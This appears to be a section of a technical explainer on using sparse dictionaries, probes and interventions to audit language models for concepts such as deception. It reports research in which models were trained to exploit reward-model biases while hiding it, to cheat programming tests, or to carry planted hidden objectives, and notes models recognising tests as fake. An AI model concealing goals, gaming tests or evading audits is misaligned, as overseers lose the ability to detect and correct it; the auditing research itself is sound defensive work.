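Even with the better method, 39% of the influence passed through something the researchers could not interpret. The completeness score, which counts individual connections instead of whole paths, is nearly the same for both methods (0.78 and 0.80). Shi and colleagues suggest that the cross-layer version does better because its shorter paths have fewer chances to pass through an error node. A rough calculation supports this. If each step avoids error nodes with probability equal to the completeness score, a path of 3.7 steps avoids them all with probability 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, and a path of 2.3 steps with probability 0.80^2.3, or 0.60. These are close to the replacement scores, so most of the improvement seems to come from shorter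 paths rather than smaller errors at each step.

Deleting the error nodes shows how much a circuit depends on them. Shi and colleagues describe another study, in which Marks and colleagues found that deleting the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the circuit, while deleting the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. In case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

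### Variance and effect

Splicing shows that the error as a whole matters, but a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much that direction matters. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that squared error is therefore the wrong training objective. They trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output instead. Their preferred version is also trained to preserve the activations at later layers, so that the model doesn't reach the same output through different computations.

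At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary dictionary, trained to reproduce the layer's activations, had about 69 latents active per token and 26,000 live latents in total. A dictionary trained to reproduce the layer's effects on the rest of the model had about 37 active latents and 15,000 live ones. The two raised the model's loss by similar amounts, the second slightly less. The number of latents needed to describe a layer thus depends on whether the aim is to reproduce its activations or its effects.

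Part of the difference in layer 10 comes from one direction, which has the highest variance in that layer, mainly because of huge values on the first token of each text. The ordinary dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, while the dictionary trained on effects had only two latents in the same cluster. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component in this direction with one from another text, at every position except the first. The model's predictions barely changed, and less than when they did the same for any of the 29 directions with the next-highest variance. An auditor who judged the ordinary dictionary by its FVU would count in its favor that it reproduces a direction the model hardly uses at most positions.

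The opposite case is more worrying for an audit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in activation space that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They call the sums of a few such directions the J-space.

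Shi and colleagues tested how much this space matters. They built a vector for each concept from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. The best 16 word directions captured a median of only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. But when the researchers swapped this component for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector instead. The rate was highest, at 88%, when they exchanged the activation's values along the two concepts' own word directions.

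This result is partly built into the method, since the researchers chose directions for their effect on the model's output and then measured that output. The rest of the activation also matters, because with the J-space suppressed the model could still write fluently and parse its input, though it did worse at more complex reasoning. The study relies on a linear approximation and on Anthropic's own models, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. Still, it is a clear example of a small component having far more effect on a particular behavior than the large remainder. Concepts found in the J-space included signs that the model recognized a test as fake, which an auditor would want to find.

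Nobody knows how much of the J-space ends up in an ordinary dictionary's residual error. The study found that only a small fraction of latents point along the J-space, and that the others mostly represent syntax and bookkeeping. But Shi and colleagues note that the study did not test whether reconstructions preserve the J-space component of an activation. That component is so small that a dictionary could lose all of it and still explain most of the variance. Researchers could find out by repeating the swap separately on a dictionary's reconstructions and its residual errors.

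## Testing a claim that a model lacks a concept

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool for this. If no feature on the complete list could contribute to deception, researchers would not need to test every possible conversation. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

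Elhage and colleagues described several obstacles to listing all of a model's features. If every neuron had one meaning, a list of the neurons would be enough. In a model with superposition, someone has to find the feature directions after training, without knowing how many there are. Some features are also rare. Language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who probably come up on fewer than one token in a million. Elhage and colleagues also warned that a safety claim has to hold on unusual inputs, so describing the model on a narrow range of text is not enough. Even a complete list would be only a step towards such a claim, since a model could combine harmless features in a harmful way.

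No current dictionary comes close to listing all of a model's features, so an auditor who wants to claim that a model lacks a concept has to test for that concept.

### Three meanings of "lacks"

The claim that a model lacks a concept of deception could mean that the model doesn't represent deception, that a given method can't read it from the activations, or that the model doesn't use it. These claims need different evidence, and Shi and colleagues put them on separate levels of a six-level scale.

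Taken literally, the claim that a model doesn't represent a concept is almost always false if a reader could detect the concept in the text. By the weakest standard, a model represents a concept if some decoder can predict the concept better with the activations than without them. The activations usually contain a lot of information about the text, so a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct much of the text and classify that. Even a model with random weights represents deception by this standard. A useful claim has to specify the decoder, which makes it a claim about what a method can read. An example is "no linear probe on layer 20 detects deception much better than chance".

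*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can detect a concept with perfect accuracy even if the model doesn't use that concept at all. An auditor may still want to know about an unused concept, because further training or an unusual prompt could cause the model to use it.

### The argument behind an empty search

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for deception, finds no latent for it and concludes that the model has no such concept. The conclusion rests on four premises about what would have happened if the model did have it:

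1. The model would represent the concept as one direction, active on few tokens, at the layer the dictionary covers.
2. The dictionary would have a latent for that direction.
3. The latent would fire on the auditor's test inputs.
4. The auditor would recognise the latent.

Each premise can fail, and the risks compound. Suppose the premises hold with probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 90%, each given the ones before it. If the model has the concept, the search would then find it only 32% of the time. An auditor who initially put the chance that the model had the concept at 50% should lower it to 40% after a search that finds nothing. These probabilities are invented, but they show how little an empty search can prove even when each premise is at least as likely to hold as to fail.

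The concept may not be a sparse direction. Some features are curved and need many latents, and others are active on a large share of tokens. A model may also represent a concept by its opposite. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a tiny image network with an output unit that is positive when an image contains no green pixel and negative when it contains one. A language model could have a feature for sincerity that is active on most text, and represent deception as its absence. A search for latents that fire on deception would then find nothing.

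A concept that people find natural may also be a complicated mixture for the model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and found that no single latent did it well. They suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. They also suggested that the dictionary might have missed or distorted the relevant concepts, but they could not tell which explanation was right.

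### Room for rare concepts in the residual error

Whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept depends mainly on its width, its training text and how common the concept is. An auditor can't ensure that a dictionary has latents for rare concepts by choosing one with a small residual error, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and when it is active, the squared length of its contribution is a tenth of the activations' average variance. If the dictionary misses the feature completely, this adds 0.000001 × 0.1, or 0.0000001, to the FVU. An FVU of 0.2 therefore has room for two million such features:

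| Feature active on one token in | Adds to the FVU | Number that fit in an FVU of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0000001 | 2 million |
| 1 billion | 0.0000000001 | 2 billion |

The calculation assumes that the missing features occur independently and point in nearly perpendicular directions. It doesn't require unusual activity on individual tokens. If two million features are missing and each is active on one token in a million, an average of two are active on each token, and each accounts for a tenth of the variance.

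An auditor could rule out even one such feature from the FVU alone only if the dictionary explained more than 99.99999% of the variance. Most of the dictionaries in earlier sections left between a tenth and a half unexplained. The much lower errors in some others were mostly due to a single dominant direction.

The error is more informative on text that contains the concept. On tokens where the feature is active, missing it adds 0.1 to the error instead of 0.0000001. An auditor can compare the error on passages with the concept and similar passages without it. A difference shows where to look, but it doesn't prove that the concept is in the error, because the two sets of passages may differ in other ways.

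### Latents that stay silent

A dictionary's latent for a concept can fail to fire when the concept is present. Absorption is one cause. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the problem more generally in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it.

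In a sample of latents from a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 scored well on automated interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent and found 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate the latent, so differences in the new text probably don't explain the failures. On average, latents in wider dictionaries fired less reliably.

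Most of the latents tested did well, but the test excluded rare ones. To be included, a latent had to fire in at least 15 passages from two million tokens and keep firing when the passages were shortened. These conditions removed 79% of the sample. The study therefore doesn't show how reliable a latent is if it fires only once in a million tokens.

A latent can also match a feature's direction but never fire for it, as two of 22 latents did in the well-trained toy dictionary from the previous section. Bal (2026) explains why in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*.

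In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, like Right and Left in the imaginary model from the first section. The closest latent pointed towards one of them. Latents in this dictionary can't have negative activations, so it never fired for the other. Forcing the latent to a negative value still strengthened the other feature in the output, so a latent that is useless for detecting a feature may work for steering it. But Bal tested only the closest latent for each feature, so a different latent may have fired.

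The 17 silent latents in Bal's deliberately bad dictionary are weaker evidence than they seem, because only one of them reached a cosine of 0.90, the threshold for a match. In a second run with tighter control over randomness, 18 features had a match, and three of the matching latents never fired.

Bal also tested 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and astronomy, on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Each concept's direction was estimated from eight prompts about the concept and eight about other things. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on the concept's prompts. Seven is too few to estimate how often a matching latent fails to fire. The other 76 concepts are a bigger concern for an auditor, because a search by direction would have found no latent for them. Directions estimated from 16 prompts are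 rough, so these failed searches are only weak evidence about whether GPT-2 small represents those concepts.

Unfamiliar combinations of features can cause failures too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial data with feature combinations absent from their training data, and the latents did not isolate the right features. Methods that searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input could isolate them almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 9B, a similar search barely lowered the average error, but average error is a poor measure of error on the unusual inputs that an auditor may care about most.

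### Building contrast examples and searching the latents

A better test starts with two sets of text, one with the concept and one without, that are otherwise as similar as possible. Matching the sets is harder than it sounds. Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before continuing.

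The test data also included difficult cases. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request, but the task was only to count its words. Without cases like these, a detector of alarming words could be mistaken for a detector of harmful intent.

The auditor then runs both sets through the dictionary and ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between the sets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose latents this way in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Unlike a search of written descriptions for a word such as "deception", this method can find a relevant latent whose description is poor. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, regard a description as weakly supported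 if it rests only on selected examples that activate the latent. They want it to predict the latent's behaviour on new text, including text that almost fits the description.

If a test for latents that differ between the two sets wrongly flags one latent in a thousand, it will wrongly flag about a thousand in a dictionary of a million. The auditor should therefore check the best candidates on new examples. Testing small groups of latents can also help, since the dictionary may have divided the concept among several.

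### Zero firings in 3,000 cases

Suppose the auditor finds a promising latent and runs it on 3,000 cases, and it never fires. If it fired on a fraction r of such cases, the probability of seeing no firings would be:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the latent fires on fewer than one in a thousand such cases. This upper limit on r is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

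If a deception latent never fires on 3,000 cases that all contain deception, it is clearly not a usable detector of that kind of deception. But the model may still represent deception in every one of them, through a different latent or in the residual error. If the cases are instead 3,000 tokens of ordinary text, the result means almost nothing, because a latent that fires on one token in a million would have a 99.7% chance of not firing on any of them. The auditor would need about three million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

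The limit also holds only if the cases are independent. If someone wrote 30 templates and filled each in 100 ways, and the latent responds to the template rather than the details, there are effectively only 30 independent cases. The limit then rises from 0.1% to about 10%. It does not cover kinds of input missing from the sample, such as other languages or a secret phrase that triggers the behaviour.

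### What direct probes find that dictionaries miss

A more sensitive test is to train a probe on the activations themselves. Board games show how large the difference can be, because researchers know exactly what a model has to keep track of. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied small models trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello games. The chess model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, so it must have tracked the pieces' positions well.

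The researchers listed 768 facts about a chessboard, one for each kind of piece on each square, such as "there is a white knight on f3". They trained hundreds of dictionaries on the model's activations and scored them in two ways. The first score takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages the F1 scores. The second uses every latent that is right at least 95% of the time when it fires, and measures how well these together reconstruct the whole board. The table gives the best result for each method:

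| Method | Chess, best single latent or probe | Chess, whole board | Othello, best single latent or probe | Othello, whole board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The 0.48 is an average F1 score, not the share of facts that the dictionary found. Even the best latent for a typical fact was a poor detector, although linear probes could read the facts almost perfectly. The dictionaries had plenty of latents (4,096 or 8,192). The whole-board score shows that much of the information was still in the dictionary, in latents that each covered only some of the cases. An auditor who insisted on one good latent per fact would have concluded that the model didn't represent where many of the pieces were.

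The gap remains in language models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on latents with probes on activations, using 113 datasets and a layer of Gemma 2 9B. They chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on test data. Adding latent probes to the available methods made the results slightly worse on average. They expected latents to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, but found no meaningful gain in any of these settings. Latent probes often did worse than activation probes when the test text differed from the training text, such as when it was in another language. A dictionary's width made little difference, while a higher L0 helped.

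Smith and colleagues found the same for harmful intent. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear probe on the activations scored above 0.99 even on new kinds of jailbreak. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training examples well. A probe on about 20 latents fit them well but did clearly worse than the direct probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionaries further on chats closed only about half the gap.

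These comparisons are somewhat unfair to dictionaries as a research tool, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this point about a physics model, in which a linear probe predicted one kind of error with a score of 0.925 but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for it. But an auditor testing a claim that a model lacks a concept already knows which concept to look for, so the probe's advantage in detecting it is what the auditor needs. If nobody has tried a direct probe, failing to find a matching latent adds little evidence that the concept is absent.

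### Probing the activation, the reconstruction and the error

The auditor can train separate probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the residual error. The pattern of results helps to show where the concept is:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Residual error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The dictionary preserves the concept, perhaps across several latents |
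| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The dictionary has lost the concept |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Both parts contain information about it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Linear probes can't read it at this layer |

In the imaginary model, the French feature is entirely in the residual error, so a probe for French would succeed on the activation and the error but fail on the reconstruction. No probe would find Backward, because the model doesn't represent it. Probes can therefore distinguish a concept the dictionary missed from one the model lacks, although a search of the latents would find neither.

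Smith and colleagues ran the first half of this test. With Google's original dictionary, a probe on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the activation when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, and 0.048 lower on the new jailbreaks. The dictionary had therefore discarded something useful for recognising harmful intent, but the loss was barely visible on easy examples. An auditor should also run all three probes on difficult and unfamiliar text.

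### When a linear probe fails

A failed linear probe does not prove that a model lacks a concept either. The first section's example from Shi and colleagues, in which two features share one number, shows why. Suppose a model adds 1 to that number when flattery is present and subtracts 1 when a threat is present, and each is independently present on 1% of tokens.

The variance of each feature is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The number's variance is twice that, and its covariance with flattery is 0.0099. The best linear prediction of flattery therefore explains this share of its variance:

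R² = 0.0099² ÷ (0.0099 × 0.0198) = 0.5

Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the frequency cancels out. A ReLU decoder is wrong about flattery only on the one token in ten thousand that has both features, so its R² is 1 − 0.0001 ÷ 0.0099, or 0.99.

The result depends on which score the auditor uses. An auditor who only wants to classify tokens could set a threshold at 0.5 and detect flattery almost perfectly, even though the linear R² is only 0.5. But if the auditor is looking for manipulation, which covers both flattery and threats, a linear probe will do no better than guessing overall. It has to give higher scores either to larger numbers or to smaller ones, so it will rank one kind of manipulation above ordinary text and the other below it. A rule based on the number's distance from zero would find both kinds, missing only the rare tokens where they cancel out.

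A dictionary could do better than a linear probe in this case. If the dictionary had one latent for flattery and another for threats, adding the two activations would detect manipulation. That is a good reason to run the latent search even though direct probes usually perform better.

Karvonen and colleagues recount a similar case with Othello, in which researchers first used a non-linear probe to read the board from a model's activations, and others later did so with a linear one. The interpretable features usually describe the board relative to the player whose turn it is, as "my piece" rather than "a black piece". A piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is not mine and white is to move. No linear function of "mine" and "black to move" can express that rule. A linear probe could therefore fail on something the model represents very clearly, because the auditor defined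 the concept differently from how the model represents it.

An auditor can try non-linear probes and different wordings of the concept, but a more flexible probe is also more likely to learn to compute the concept from other information in the activations.

### Control tasks

A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own training rather than from the model's representations. One version assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The model should not represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them well on new sentences has memorised which label goes with each word. High accuracy on the real concept is then weak evidence that the model represents it, unless that accuracy is clearly higher than on the random labels.

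A linear probe's training accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has a concept. A probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions can usually fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, including a random one. The auditor has to test the probe on new examples, preferably with different words and topics.

A copy of the model with random weights is a useful baseline for probes as well as latents. If a probe for deception worked equally well on the random copy and the real model, it would probably be responding to particular words.

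Controls protect against false positives, but the auditor should also check for false negatives by running the probe on concepts that the model certainly has and that are about as rare and abstract as deception. If the probe can't find those, its failure to find deception isn't evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Interventions

An intervention changes the activation and measures how the model's behaviour changes, which can show whether the model uses a concept. The edit should leave the residual error alone. If z is the list of latent activations and z′ is the edited list, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

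x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

In the imaginary model, the dictionary uses latent 3 to reconstruct the activation (3, 4, 1) as (3, 4, 0). Turning that latent off with the formula gives (0, 0, 1), so the French component remains. If the auditor instead replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, the result would be (0, 0, 0). The model would stop treating the text as French, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that latent 3 was responsible.

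When a probe has found a concept, the auditor can delete the direction the probe uses and see whether the model behaves differently. Amnesic probing is based on this idea, and is one of several methods that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits with reducing false discoveries. None of these methods fully establishes whether the model uses the information a probe can read.

An edit with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. The model may compute the same thing in two places, and if either is enough, deleting one changes nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe the opposite error, from a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues. An edit in that study changed the model's answer by sending a signal along a route the model did not normally use, so it didn't show how the unedited model reached its answer.

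### Prompting and fine-tuning

The auditor should also check whether the model can use the concept. For deception, the auditor could ask the model to define it, pick out deceptive statements, explain why they are deceptive, or write a character who deceives others. If the model does this well on new examples, the claim that it has no concept of deception is false, whatever the dictionary contains. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could name the London boroughs that had no latents in the widest dictionary trained on its activations.

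Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have misunderstood the request or been trained to refuse it. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few examples can help with both problems. If the copy learns to detect deception from 20 examples but needs thousands to learn an invented concept of similar difficulty, the original model probably already had most of what it needed to detect deception. Without the comparison, the copy's success could mean that fine-tuning taught it something new.

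Prompting tests the whole model, while a dictionary or probe covers a particular layer. A model may recognise deception when asked but not represent it when processing the text the auditor is investigating. Prompting can therefore refute a claim that the model lacks the concept entirely, but it can't show that the model represented deception in a given conversation.

### Planting a concept to find the detection limit

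If all of these tests come back negative, the auditor needs to know how likely they were to find the concept had it been there. The most direct way to measure this is to plant a concept and test for it.

The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on an invented concept, such as a fictional company that the model should treat with suspicion, and checks from the copy's behaviour that it has learned the concept. The auditor then trains a dictionary for the copy in the same way as the original one, on text that mentions the company at a chosen frequency. A colleague who doesn't know what the concept is carries out the usual search, with a brief as general as in a real audit. Repeating this at lower and lower frequencies gives a detection limit, the frequency below which the search stops being reliable.

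Suppose the search finds all 20 of 20 planted concepts at the frequency of interest. The auditor can then be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such concepts, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. At that success rate, failing to find the concept in question would lower a 50% prior probability that the model has it to at most about 12%. If the search had found only 10 of the 20, the same failure would lower the probability to about 33%. The auditor can thus use one measured success rate instead of guesses for the four premises.

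Training a dictionary for every planted concept may take too much compute. The auditor can instead add an artificial direction to the activations on chosen tokens and find the weakest signal that a probe can detect. This tests the probe but not the dictionary, which was not trained on activations containing that direction. The auditor can also use natural concepts of known frequency, as Templeton and colleagues did with chemical elements and London boroughs.

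A detection limit applies only to concepts that resemble the planted ones. Planting a concept by fine-tuning may produce a stronger and cleaner feature than ordinary training does, which would make the search look better than it is. The limit also applies only to the dictionary used to measure it. Retraining changed the number of silent latents in Bal's bad dictionary, and Bal advises revalidating a dictionary's latents after each retraining.

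## What audits with dictionaries have found and how to word their results

Researchers can measure how often an audit misses something only if they already know what it should find. Since 2025, they have therefore planted behaviours in language models and asked auditors to find them, without telling the auditors what they were.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Language models often learn from a second model, called a reward model, that scores their responses. Anthropic's researchers invented an Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor.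 They trained the target on documents about this study, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and some of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The first three found the hidden objective, but the fourth did not, despite extensive efforts.

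The fourth team, which lost, could not have used a dictionary because it had no access to activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. But an account from the United Nations University says that searching the training data by meaning also sometimes worked. The fourth team lacked the training data too, so the game doesn't show that the other teams won because of dictionaries.

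### The same game with AI agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the human players with AI agents that could chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its latents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic used this same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

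The most important result for absence claims is that the audit's success depended on the dictionary's training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, on the same target, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own training data but failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about the Oxford study. An auditor using the second dictionary might have wrongly reported that the model had no concept of reward-model bias. In a real audit, nobody knows which documents the dictionary must be trained on.

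Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents cited no latent for reward-model bias in general in their reports. The SAE did not reliably help the agents under any condition tested.

Agents did better with a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model often described the target's behaviour as a known reward-model bias, and agents could find the root cause without seeing any training data. This suggests that the activations contained the concept that the dictionary didn't show, but it doesn't prove it, because the model writing the descriptions started as a copy of the target and so had already learned about the Oxford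 study.

The results also depended on the layer. They came from autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model still yielded features related to individual biases, but none related to reward models.

### Audits of many planted behaviours

One game can't show how a tool performs in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or scepticism about AI regulation. An agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool, then had to submit ten guesses. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

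The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and did not use the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

An SAE clearly helped in one case. On one model, the agent detected the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The improvement came because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

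In another case, the audit failed even though the dictionary contained useful evidence. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The agents saw SAE latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating.

Some of the failures may also come from how the researchers used the dictionary. They took an open one that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released for the original Llama model, and collected latents only on 50 general prompts. For example, they would probably have missed a latent that fires only when someone asks for citations on AI safety.

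### How the planting affects the result

Across all tools, the agents in *AuditBench* succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. A success rate measured on planted behaviours therefore depends on how they were planted.

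Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when they mixed examples of the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. It was usually harder still in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's responses. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

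No simple rule predicts which planted behaviours will be easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases. One interpretability tool revealed less about a gender bias in models that kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40). The same tool revealed more about a racial bias in models that were more accurate in their subject area (correlation 0.49).

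An auditor who measures a detection limit should therefore plant concepts in several ways, including the hard ones, and report the results separately.

### A dictionary shared by several models

Normally, an auditor who gets a new model has to train a new dictionary and work out again what its latents mean. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose doing this once for a panel of models and reusing the result. Their atlas is a kind of crosscoder with one encoder and a separate decoder for each model. All the models read the same text, and the encoder turns their activations into one shared list of latents. Each decoder then tries to rebuild its own model's activations from that list. For a panel of four models with activations h₁ to h₄:

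z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

ĥ₁ = D₁z, ĥ₂ = D₂z, ĥ₃ = D₃z, ĥ₄ = D₄z

To attach a new model, the auditor runs it and the panel on the same neutral text, and fits one linear decoder D that predicts the new model's activation h from z. The atlas itself doesn't change. The part of h that it can't reconstruct is:

r = h − Dz

The auditor then trains a second dictionary on r to describe what the new model does that the atlas doesn't cover.

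Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They trained two atlases with 65,536 latents each, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, and attached the missing model to each afterwards. They then planted three objectives in Mistral and Qwen by adding small sets of weights. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, defend the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and slip in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

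For each objective, they trained the second dictionary, with 4,096 latents, on responses that showed the objective and on matched ones that did not. They ranked the latents by how much more active they were on the first group. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six runs, three for each model. They also trained an ordinary SAE and a two-model crosscoder of the usual kind, but only for Mistral:

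| Method | Models tested | Average rank of the best latent for the objective | Training data for each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas with second dictionary | Mistral, Qwen | 1 | 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts |
| Crosscoder for Mistral and Llama | Mistral | 9 | 400 million tokens |
| SAE | Mistral | 12 | 400 million tokens |

The other two methods failed only in that they didn't put the objective at the top of the list. An auditor who read the first 20 or so latents would probably have found it with any of the three methods. The results are therefore evidence that the atlas saves time, but not that ordinary dictionaries miss planted objectives.

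The atlas may also have had an unfair advantage in its training data. For the dessert brand in Mistral, 59% of the tokens used to train the second dictionary came from responses to prompts that brought out the objective. The objective must have been much rarer in the 400 million tokens used for the other methods, and dictionaries learn common concepts first. Wu and Che argue that the atlas helps by removing what the models have in common, so the planted objective has less competition for latents. Training an ordinary SAE on the same few transcripts would show how much of the advantage comes from the training text rather than the atlas.

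The method also requires prompts that bring out the behaviour. Before any intervention, the models showed the planted objective on every audit prompt. An auditor who already has such prompts knows that something is wrong and wants to find how the model represents it, which is easier than finding a behaviour nobody has seen.

Wu and Che then pushed the models' activations away from the top six latents while the models wrote their responses. At the strongest setting, the planted objective disappeared. Responses to the matched control prompts didn't show the objective before or after the edit, so this control can't be used to detect other damage. Wu and Che warn that the edit can make answers generic and treat it only as a diagnostic tool.

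### What the leftover part contains

The leftover part, r, must include a lot of ordinary activity, because it holds more than half of the variance. The atlas's FVU was 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, compared with 0.31 to 0.53 for models in the panels. Running the models on the atlas's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.27 for Mistral and 1.04 for Qwen.

For Mistral with a planted objective, an appendix gives an FVU of only 0.117. The 0.59 figure is calculated per dimension, so the difference may come from a few dimensions with very large values. An auditor should state how the FVU in a report was calculated.

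Whether something is left over also depends on the panel. If every model has a concept of deception, the atlas will probably have a latent for it, and the second dictionary may show nothing. An active atlas latent also doesn't prove that the new model has the concept, because the encoder's only input is the panel's activations. Wu and Che therefore also require evidence from the new model, such as a strong direction in its decoder or a change in behaviour after an intervention.

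In the original Qwen model, which had nothing planted in it, they found leftover latents for emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Steering away from these latents reduced the model's refusals on political topics from 100% to 64%, and the share of its answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. They describe this as a finding about Qwen relative to the four models in the panel and the prompts used. If the panel had included models trained more like Qwen, the atlas might have included the same latents.

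### How developers use dictionaries in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. For its Claude 4 card in 2025, Anthropic used an agent that tested the model through hundreds of conversations, not the agent that could inspect latents. By 2026, Anthropic was frequently using interpretability tools in its system cards.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a dictionary for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers pick out important latents by estimating how strongly each one affects the model's output.

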